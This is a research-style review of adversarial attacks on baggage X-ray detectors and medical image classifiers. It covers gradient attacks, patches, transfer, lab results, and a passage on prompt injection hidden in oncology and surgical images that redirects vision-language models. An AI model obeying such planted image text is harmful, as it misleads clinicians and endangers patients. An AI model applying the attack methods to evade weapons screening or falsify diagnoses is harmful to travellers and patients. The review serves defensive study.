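# Adversarial Manipulation of Airport Baggage Screening and Medical Image Diagnosis

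## How software reads bag scans and medical images, and how its input can be altered

Adversarial manipulation of image recognition means deliberately altering an image, or the scene in front of a scanner, so that software gives a wrong result. Airports X-ray carry-on bags, and recognition software can mark possible knives and firearms in the scans. Hospitals use related software to estimate whether a shadow on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), a nodule on a CT scan or a mole in a photograph is malignant. Someone who manipulates the input could get a weapon past the software, hide a cancer, or make a healthy patient appear to have one.

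Researchers call the altered image or object an adversarial input. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker changes the trained model's input but not the model itself. Corrupting the data a model learns from is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.

### How a scanner makes the picture

An X-ray picture is a map of how much of a beam got through. A beam that enters an object with intensity I0 comes out the other side with intensity

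I = I0 · exp(−μx)

where x is the thickness of the material, μ (the attenuation coefficient) measures how strongly each unit of thickness weakens the beam, and exp is the exponential function. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, a study of attacks on bag scanners, start from the behaviour of a thin slice, which removes a fraction μΔx of whatever reaches it. The value of μ depends on the material's density and atomic composition. If μ is 0.5 per centimetre, two centimetres let through exp(−1), or about 37% of the beam, and four centimetres let through about 14%.

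A single measurement can't always distinguish thin metal from thick plastic, since a sheet only 0.2 centimetres thick with a μ of 5 also lets through 37%. Security scanners therefore measure at two beam energies. According to *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), a paper on detector design, most of the weakening at a tube voltage of about 80 kilovolts comes from photoelectric absorption, which rises roughly with the fourth power of the atomic number. At about 140 kilovolts, Compton scattering dominates, and it depends on density. *XSeg* (2026), which presents a large set of bag scans, notes that both beams cross the same thickness. For a single material, the thickness therefore cancels out, and the ratio of ln(I0/I) at the two energies equals the ratio of the two values of μ, which helps identify the material.

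The scanner looks up a colour for each result. *Baggage scanners and their use as an imaging resource* describes the usual scheme, in which organic material (effective atomic number below 11), including explosives, appears in shades of orange and heavier elements such as steel (above 18) appear blue or purple. Materials in between appear green. Empty areas appear white, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that regions which stop the beam completely appear black. Where two items overlap, their colours blend because the scanner measures only their combined effect on the beam. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* lists this among the reasons bag images are hard for people to search.

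None of these colours comes from the item's surface. The scan shows shape and material but not paint, print or pattern, which is why, according to Liu and colleagues, visual tricks developed for ordinary cameras do not work on bag scanners. Mammograms are also X-ray shadows, shown in grey. A CT scanner combines many X-ray views into a three-dimensional picture that a reader can go through slice by slice. A skin photograph records ordinary light, so it does capture surface colour.

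Most checkpoint machines still produce flat images from a single view, according to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025). Newer machines either image an item from several angles (*Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, 2020) or use CT.

### From picture to alarm or diagnosis

The software receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually between 0 and 255 for each colour of each pixel. A detector turns that grid into a list of boxes, each with a position, the name of an item, such as "knife", and a confidence score. It often produces several boxes for the same knife, so a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest score and discards the near-duplicates. Detectors learn from labelled scans, and the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) identifies the shortage of such scans, especially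 of firearm parts, as the main obstacle to progress.

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image. Given a mammogram, a CT slice or a photograph of a mole, it returns a score for "malignant", and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a positive finding. A detector also needs a threshold for raising alarms.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) built a mammogram classifier for their attack experiments in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. Before any attack, they tested it on 74 images with cancer and 364 without. At a threshold of 0.5, it correctly identified 44 of the cancers and missed 30 (false negatives). It cleared 319 of the images without cancer and flagged the other 45 (false positives). A lower threshold would catch more cancers but cause more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse.

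At a checkpoint, a false negative is a missed threat, such as a knife in a bag, and a false positive is an alarm over something harmless. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues provoked false positives by packing L-shaped metal brackets, which look rather like firearms in a scan. Their best detector had raised no false alarms on its ordinary test images, but it flagged 11.5% of the images with brackets. The bracket images also came from a different make of scanner, which may explain part of the rise.

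Error counts depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUC, which does not. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if two cancers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cancer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a cancer and a healthy case. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Researchers can also calculate an AUC for people who grade their judgements. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, 14 readers gave a percentage chance of malignancy for each breast, so their performance could be compared directly with that of a model whose AUC was 0.876.

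A good AUC is a poor guide to the errors a classifier makes at the threshold in use. Zhou and colleagues ran their classifier at two image resolutions and got an AUC of 0.82 both times, but at a threshold of 0.5 it produced 45 false positives at the higher resolution and 61 at the lower.

Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). For example, if a set of test bags contains two knives, a detector might return three boxes for knives, in decreasing order of confidence, around a knife, a belt buckle and the other knife. At the first knife, 1 of 1 boxes is right, and at the second, 2 of 3 are right. In the simplest version of the measure, the average precision for knives is the mean of 1 and 0.67, or 83 on a scale of 100. A knife the detector missed would count as zero. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all kinds of item. Gaus and colleagues' best detector scored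 91 for firearms, 88 for firearm parts and 85 for knives, which gives an mAP of 88. The mean can obscure a low score on one kind of item. Another detector in the same test had an mAP of 83 but scored only 73 on knives.

### Where people sit

At most checkpoints a screener looks at every scan and either clears the bag or sends it to a secondary search. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes this search as typically a test for traces of explosive and a search by hand. The rules of the European Union (2023) permit detection software in combination with explosive detection equipment for items carried by people other than passengers. A screener who cannot decide whether an item is prohibited must reject it or screen it again.

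Software can also screen images before an operator does. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports European approval of a detector for "alarm-only" screening, in which an operator opens the image only if the software raises an alarm. If the software raises no alarm for a bag that contains a prohibited item, nobody looks at the image. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) publishes a list of detection systems that have passed its tests. In July 2026 it listed products from two developers, both for CT scanners (ECAC, 2026).

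A hospital scanner sends its images, in the standard DICOM file format, to the PACS, the system that stores and distributes them. A radiologist opens the scan from there, marks and interprets the findings, and other physicians act on the result. Software may score the same file before or alongside the radiologist. The radiologist usually knows more than the software because they have the patient's history and earlier scans. But Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) stress in *CT-GAN* that everyone after the storage step relies on one file, so a change made before diagnosis reaches all of them.

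### Four ways to alter the input

An attacker needs access to the input and enough knowledge of the model to choose a change that works. NIST separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture, settings and training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit images and see the answers, with many cases in between. An attacker who cannot submit images can build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Liu and colleagues assume this in their black-box tests, where the attacker has a model trained for the same task but never sees the one in the scanner. White-box tests measure the worst case, but black-box results are the more realistic guide to what an outsider could do at an airport.

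The best-known alteration is a perturbation too faint to see. The attacker changes many pixel values slightly, in a pattern calculated to mislead a model, and keeps the total change below a fixed limit. This requires write access to the image file between the scanner and the software. A hospital insider, an intruder on the hospital's network, or a patient who sends in a skin photograph might have that access, but a passenger with a suitcase does not. Zhou and colleagues argue that a radiologist may still notice the software's error, because a report of cancer does not fit an image in which the breast looks healthy. This works only if the radiologist reads the image independently of the software.

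Other attacks are visible. NIST cites printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that make software misread road signs. Pasting a patch into a medical image again requires access to the file, and Zhou and colleagues expect that people would usually spot it. With baggage, the attacker can instead add a physical object to the bag, shaped to make the detector miss the weapon. The attacker needs no access to the scanner's computer, but still needs a model to practise on to work out the shape. A screener can see the object, but an extra piece of metal may not look odd among a bag's jumbled contents. Liu and colleagues don't count hiding the weapon behind another item as an adversarial attack, so the weapon stays in view and a screener who studies the image has a chance to find it.

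Content tampering changes what the image shows. Mirsky and colleagues wrote software that adds a tumour to a CT scan or removes one, leaving surroundings that look anatomically right. The attacker needs to get access to the scan on its way to the radiologist, but needs no knowledge of any diagnostic model, because the aim is a convincing picture. Unlike an invisible perturbation, which makes the software misread the image, tampering may leave both the software and the radiologist reading the image correctly but reaching the wrong conclusion about the patient. When Zhou and colleagues asked five breast radiologists to pick out mammograms altered in this way, they identified between 29% and 71% of them, even though they knew they were judging whether the images were real.

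Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can treat words inside an image as instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) placed instructions in cancer images in tiny or low-contrast lettering that a person might not notice. The attacker needs access to the user's input but not to the model. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) say that an attack on surgical video would likely happen at the connection between the camera unit and the model. They also tried text laid out like the device information on a surgical screen, which a surgeon could see but would have no reason to question. Plain classifiers and detectors don't follow instructions, so this attack does not apply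 to them in the same form.

### Ordinary error on unusual cases

The word "adversarial" is also used for images that nobody has altered. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) use "natural adversarial anatomy" to mean real images of unusual bodies. They collected 200 images, half showing typical anatomy and half showing rare variants such as an extra finger or a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys have grown together. The questions were simple: how many fingers, how many kidneys, and on which side is the tip of the heart?

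Across 25 vision-language models, mean accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. Three medical students averaged 91% on the typical images and 83% on the rare ones. When the models were wrong, they usually described typical anatomy. For example, when shown a single fused kidney, they answered "two" in 96% of cases. Within one family of models, the largest was barely more accurate on the rare cases than the smallest (25.9% versus 25.0%). Telling eight models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of them and lowered it for the eighth.

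These figures have limits. GPT-5, which scored highest of the 25 models on rare anatomy at 44%, and most of the other well-known models tested date from 2025 and have successors. Counting kidneys is also not diagnosis, and Mayer and colleagues do not claim to have shown worse care for patients with unusual anatomy. Another of their results is relevant to deliberate attacks. When the question's text falsely led the models to expect unusual anatomy, the pattern reversed and they failed on the typical images. A model that relies this heavily on accompanying text is at least a plausible target for anyone who can add to that text.

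Even so, the two problems need different measurements. Horseshoe kidney affects about 1 person in 500, so a model that always counts two kidneys will make that mistake about once in 500 patients. A large enough sample of ordinary patients will show that rate, but not how often an attack would succeed, because the attacker chooses the patient or bag and deliberately makes the case difficult.

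## Why a small change can reverse a diagnosis

A classifier combines tens of thousands of pixel values into one score. Changes too small to notice in any single pixel can therefore add up to a large change in the score if they all push it the same way.

### A worked example with a linear score

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score, s. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), converts the score into a probability. Suppose such a classifier is given a grey photograph of a mole with 50,000 pixels, about as many as in a 224-by-224 image, a common input size. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average absolute value is 0.005. The photograph gets a score of −3, which means the mole has about a 5% chance of being malignant.

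An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, or about 5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then adds an average of 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001 to the score, so 50,000 pixels together add 5. This raises the score to +2 and the probability of malignancy to about 88%.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. With weights of similar size, the typical total is 0.0001 × √50,000, or about 0.02.

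Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that the score can rise by εmn when an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and each pixel can change by at most ε. They also found that training on images with random noise gives little protection against an attack. A network for reading handwritten digits got 89.4% of attacked images wrong, and versions trained on randomly perturbed digits still got 86% to 90% wrong.

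Under this rule, extra pixels do not always help the attacker. If each pixel splits into four identical ones that divide its weight equally, n quadruples but m falls to a quarter of its value, so the attack still adds 5.

### Finding the direction in a deep network

A deep network passes the image through many layers, so no single set of pixel weights applies to every image. But designers build most networks from largely linear parts, which make training easier, so the output changes almost linearly when the image changes slightly. The gradient at a given image provides the local weights, which are the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes.

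Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the network's internal settings. J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs the image through the network, works backwards from the loss to get the gradient, and keeps only its sign, +1 or −1 for each pixel. The attacker then multiplies these signs by ε and adds the result to x to get the attacked image, x_adv. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss.

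For a linear classifier this single step is the most damaging change possible within the limit. One that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors made 99% errors after it, at an ε of 0.25 (large, but people could still read the digits). In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recalculates the direction each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update in essentially this form:

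xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the length of one step. Π is projection, which moves the image back to the nearest one in the allowed set x + S, where S contains every perturbation the attacker may use. If S allows each pixel to change by at most 0.02, projection clips any larger change to 0.02. With an α of 0.005, a pixel that starts at 0.500 reaches 0.520 after four upward steps. A fifth step would bring it to 0.525, so projection returns it to 0.520. Other pixels may reverse direction before reaching the limit as the gradient changes.

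Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, although the perturbations were far apart. An image thus has many different adversarial perturbations that are about equally harmful. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much more harmful ones, but allowed that rare, worse perturbations might exist.

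### Patches that work on any image

A perturbation of this kind suits one image. A patch has to work on images its maker has never seen, wherever it lands in the picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, achieved this by optimising an average:

p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The function A pastes patch p into image x at location l, after a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the network gives the attacker's chosen label ŷ, and E is the average over randomly drawn images, locations and transformations. The best patch, p̂, maximizes this average. In each round, a computer pastes the current patch into random images at random positions, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the probability of ŷ, and adjusts only the patch's pixels. Changes that work against only one background tend to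 average out.

"Adversarial Patch" describes a printed patch that changed a network's classification of a photographed banana from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. The paper suggests that the patch exploits how classifiers learn. Each training image has one correct label even if it shows several things, so the network learns to identify the most conspicuous item, and the optimised patch is more conspicuous than real objects.

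If that is right, a detector should label the patch a toaster and still find everything else, as Brown and colleagues expected. In a bag scan, such a patch would add a false object without hiding the knife. An attacker who wants to hide the knife needs to optimize instead for lowering the detector's score for the knife itself.

### Competing explanations

The methods find adversarial inputs but don't explain why trained networks have so many of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that "there is no widely accepted explanation".

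Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can fool a network because it behaves almost linearly. Their evidence was that their one-step attack works well on many kinds of network. They also tested the attack on a strongly non-linear model that responds only near stored examples. It still caused 55% errors on digits, but the model's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. Later measurements suggest that near-linearity is not the full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the output bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. Mądry and colleagues also found harmful perturbations that point partly against the original gradient. A linear estimate is evidently good enough to find an attack, but this does not show that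 linearity causes the weakness.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data. They call any number computed from an image a feature, f(x). With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and non-robust if small perturbations to the image can remove that correlation. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use a faint pattern as readily as a visible one if it predicts the label.

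The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers perturbed each training image until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as correct, so a picture of a dog might be labelled a cat. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. When the labels instead followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the label in ordinary images.

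This is the strongest experimental evidence for any of the explanations, but it does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite attacks from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a truly useful feature should work across many ways of learning. If the features account holds for a mole classifier, some of the classifier's accuracy may come from textures no dermatologist can see, and making it ignore them could make its diagnoses less accurate.

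A third explanation is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, where one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% errors. To resist perturbations of a fixed size per coordinate, any learning method needs roughly √d times as many examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For 50,000 pixels, √d is about 224. A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images showed a similar pattern, although real images are not bell-shaped clouds. Under attack, it classified almost all of its training images correctly but only 47% of new ones. More data may not close the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard classifiers, however. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that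 extra data can widen this gap in simple models.

Other researchers attribute this weakness to the number of dimensions. According to several theorems, if the images of each class spread smoothly enough through the space of possible images, almost every image lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested that condition in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking the same photographs to several sizes. As resolution rose, each class occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space, so the condition failed, yet attacks became easier. The theorems predict this pattern correctly, but they can't explain it because their condition doesn't hold.

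*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures how widely the images that a network confidently assigns to one class can vary. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. The images that a standard network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions resisted attack better. But the sampling began from random noise and stopped once the network was confident, so the samples probably kept much of the noise's variety. To that extent, the high count only shows again that the network is vulnerable and doesn't explain why.

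### Why attacks transfer

Most of these accounts also predict that images altered to fool one model will often fool others. Goodfellow and colleagues expected different models trained for the same task to learn similar weights, so that changing an image in one direction would mislead them all. They altered images to fool a deep network, then gave the same images to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and the model that responds only near stored examples did so 54.3% of the time.

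Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the relabelled images, which contained perturbations made for a sixth network. Attacks on the sixth network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. Schmidt and colleagues' proof uses only one perturbation per class, regardless of the classifier, so a shortage of data would also produce transfer.

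Attackers can also design a patch to fool networks they did not optimise it on. Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four networks together and tested it on a fifth, which it fooled far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. A printed patch also fooled a phone app whose network they had not studied, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### Are medical images especially exposed?

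In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argue that medical imaging systems are especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks. One reason they give is that hospitals take images in fixed positions and at fixed exposures, so an attack doesn't have to work across different angles and lighting. This helps an attacker who puts a patch in front of the lens, but it makes little difference to one who edits the file afterwards, because the angle and lighting of any image are fixed once it is taken. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that standardisation may also help defenders, by making defences for one type of image more practical.

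They also point out that specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis. If an attacker alters only borderline cases, a later reviewer can hardly prove that the resulting diagnosis is wrong. This makes the attack harder to detect, but it is easier to carry out only if the case is also borderline for the software. In the worked example, a mole with a score of −3 needs a change of 0.012 per pixel to reach zero, while a mole with a score of −0.5 needs 0.002.

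*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) measures the "label sharpness" of image datasets, which is high when images that look alike have different labels, as when a small tumour is the only difference between two breast scans. Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 times higher in seven sets of radiology images than in four sets of everyday images. Models trained on sharper data were usually more vulnerable to a one-step attack, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.77 depending on the network and the size of the attack. These correlations are suggestive at best, because they come from only eleven datasets that differ in many other ways.

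Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) claim most directly, in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, that medical image classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday images. Their medical classifiers failed at changes below 1/255 per pixel, whereas they say everyday images often need more than 8/255. But the 8/255 figure comes from another group's experiments, in which the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label out of many, while in a two-class medical test any error is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues had also already changed a network's answer on an everyday photograph with a perturbation the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

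Ma and colleagues attribute this vulnerability mainly to networks that are too large for simple medical tasks. They infer this from how steeply the loss rises around sample images. However, size alone is unlikely to be the problem, since Mądry and colleagues found that networks need more capacity to withstand strong attacks.

The argument from shared components has the best support. Finlayson and colleagues observed that nearly all successful medical classifiers started from one of a few networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. An attacker can download the same networks. In the researchers' transfer tests, however, the substitute model had the same design as the target, which favours the attacker.

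In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested how well attacks developed on a substitute model transfer to the target model, using eye photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue. Pretraining both models on ImageNet could dramatically increase transfer, even between different designs. Training the two models on different data reduced it considerably, and also giving them different designs reduced it further. The risk therefore depends on how much of a system is public, and a baggage detector built from the same public parts could be vulnerable too. A hospital whose supplier trains on private images is harder to attack from outside than the early tests suggest.

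### From the formula to the workflow

All of these results assume that the altered image reaches the model. The set S represents what the attacker can do, but researchers usually choose it so that people will not notice the change, rather than basing it on what an intruder could reach in a hospital. A limit of 0.02 per pixel, for example, does not describe what a passenger can do, because a passenger can change only what is in the bag.

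Finlayson and colleagues describe hypothetical workflows. In one, an insurer pays for skin surgery only if its software confirms the diagnosis from a photograph, and a dishonest dermatologist adds a perturbation to borderline images before sending them. The mathematics explains why the software would give the wrong answer, but whether the dermatologist could alter the file depends on who controls it between the camera and the insurer.

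## Laboratory tests on medical image classifiers

Most experiments on attacks against medical image classifiers use public images and models that the researchers trained themselves. Finlayson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2018, on retinal, chest and skin images. Later studies reused much of its data and changed its conditions one at a time, so readers can see how much the result depends on what the attacker knows.

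### The 2018 experiment

Finlayson and colleagues built three yes-or-no classifiers. The first checked retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) serious enough to refer to a specialist. The second checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the third distinguished melanoma from benign moles in magnified skin photographs. The researchers set aside about 12% of the retinal images and 15% of the others for testing.

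Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the medical images. The researchers did not tune the training settings for each task. The classifiers still reached AUCs of 0.91 on eye images, 0.94 on chest images and 0.86 on skin images, roughly in line with the published systems the researchers were imitating.

They then attacked every test image with projected gradient descent, taking 20 steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.02, and always pushing the classifier towards the wrong answer. They also made adversarial patches using Brown and colleagues' method. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary image at the same scale, the one the classifier had most confidently assigned to the wrong class. The table gives the accuracy, with the AUC in brackets.

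| Test images | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| Perturbation, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Perturbation, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Ordinary image patch | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
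| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

An AUC of 0 means that every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one, which is much worse than the 0.5 that guessing would give. Random damage to the images could not produce this result. The attacker has to know the right answer for each image and push the score the other way.

The control patch shows how much damage comes from covering part of the image. On skin images, it lowered the AUC to about chance and the accuracy to 67.5%, so an ordinary patch does considerable harm, but far less than an optimised one. On chest X-rays, it lowered the AUC to 0.54 but left the accuracy almost unchanged at 92.1%. Most of the X-rays probably showed no collapsed lung, in which case a classifier that clears nearly every patient is usually right.

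"Black-box" had a narrow meaning in this experiment. The attacker's substitute was a separately trained ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target, and according to Bortsova and colleagues it was trained on the same images. An outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely have such a close copy. Even with this substitute, the target still classified 37.9% of the perturbed skin images correctly. The black-box patch was more effective on the same images, perhaps because a patch optimised to work on many images and in many positions depends less on the details of one network.

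### The mole that became malignant

A figure in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) made the experiment widely known. The left panel shows a photograph of a benign mole, which the classifier labels benign with more than 99% confidence. The middle panel shows what looks like coloured static. The right panel shows the sum of the two, which looks the same as the original to a person, but the classifier labels it malignant with 100% confidence.

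The 100% confidence is the classifier's own output, and it reflects how far the attack pushed the score. In the linear example earlier, a score of +2 corresponded to a probability of 88%. A score of +8 would correspond to 99.97%, and an attacker who has room left under the limit can keep raising the score. Across all the white-box perturbations in the 2018 experiment, the average confidence was 100.0%, compared with 94.1% on unaltered skin images, so a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor would not have caught the wrong answers.

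Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that such a pattern of static has a near-zero probability of arising by chance, so the figure is not evidence that the classifier often mistakes benign moles for melanomas in normal use. The lower half of the figure shows a cruder method, in which someone rotates the photograph of a mole to a carefully chosen angle. Dermatologists can hold a camera at any angle, so the rotation would be hard to distinguish from ordinary practice.

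### Easier to fool, and easier to catch

Ma and colleagues repeated the white-box tests with the same three kinds of image, again on ResNet-50, to find how small the change could be. They tried four attacks, with limits on the change ranging from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, a single grey level, the three attacks that work in many small steps left fewer than 0.5% of images correctly classified. The one-step attack was nearly as effective on eye and chest images but left 30% of skin images correctly classified.

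The attack succeeded more often when the classifier had more diagnoses to choose from. Under a one-step attack with changes limited to 0.3/255, the classifier correctly labelled 16% of chest X-rays when it had two possible labels, 10% with three and 3% with four. Changes this small work when made directly to the image data in the computer's memory, but saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would lose much of the perturbation because the file stores only whole grey levels.

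Before any attack, Ma and colleagues' two-label chest classifier had an accuracy of 94% but an AUC of only 0.61. It was already poor at telling sick from healthy, so its collapse under attack is weak evidence of how a good classifier would perform.

Ma and colleagues point to the texture of medical images, as well as oversized networks, to explain why the classifiers are vulnerable to attack. They mapped which pixels most affected the output and found that in some medical images these covered a much larger area than in everyday photographs, which gives an attacker more influential pixels to alter. They call this only a partial explanation, since everyday photographs can have complex textures too.

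Ma and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that software could easily recognise the attacked images. A network turns each image into a list of internal values before it gives a label, and the researchers trained simple detectors to use these values to tell clean images from attacked ones. Detectors using the values from a late layer reached AUCs above 0.98 against all four attacks. Another kind, which measures how close an image's output scores are to those of training images from the same class, exceeded 0.99. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. A detector trained on one attack also recognised the others.

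The explanation seems to be that the attacks disturb the whole picture. In a photograph of a cat, an attack moved the region that most influenced the network from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, the most influential region moved from the lesion to areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which left internal values that stood out as unusual.

However, the attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier and made no attempt to avoid the detector. The skin test was also small, with 107 images set aside. Ma and colleagues expected that an attack concentrated on the diseased area might be harder to detect. *LatAtk*, a later paper, presents an attack that focuses on lesions and is meant to transfer between models. High detection scores against attacks developed for everyday photographs are therefore weak evidence of protection against an attacker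 who adapts.

### When the attacker has a different model

Bortsova and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the attacker has a near-copy of the target. They used about 89,000 retinal photographs, 112,000 chest X-rays and 328,000 small images of lymph node tissue, where the task was to detect the spread of breast cancer. For each image type, they split the development images into two halves with no patients in common. They trained the target on one half and the attacker's substitute on the same half, the other half, or part of the other half. They also varied the architecture, using two common designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

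The limit was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels. The table shows the target's AUC when neither network was pretrained.

| Attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same design, half as many other images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
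| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many other images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An attacker with a different model design and half as many images of their own lowered the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.80, a modest loss compared with the near-zero figures of 2018. The test still favored the attacker in one respect, because their images came from the same collection as the target's. Images from another hospital, with different scanners and patients, would presumably make a worse substitute.

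Attacks on retinal images and chest X-rays were more effective when the target and substitute networks had both been pretrained on ImageNet. When the two networks also shared a design and training images, the retinal AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00, and it fell to 0.24 even when the designs differed. On chest X-rays with the same design, it fell from 0.78 to 0.31. On lymph node images, where pretraining had not improved accuracy, pretrained targets kept a higher AUC under attack (0.61) than targets without pretraining (0.41). Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the more a network keeps from its pretraining, the better it performs and the more it resembles other networks pretrained the same way.

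Another experiment tested whether a small private dataset protects a hospital. The target classifier was trained on about 3,900 retinal photographs, and the attacker had ten times as many, with no overlap. Without pretraining, the attack lowered the target's AUC only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a classifier with an AUC of 0.61 is of little use to a clinic. With pretraining, the attack lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.13, or to 0.45 if the attacker's model had a different architecture from the target's. Private images alone therefore do not protect a model built from publicly available components, at least for retinal photographs. The AUC fell much less in the same test on chest X-rays and lymph node images.

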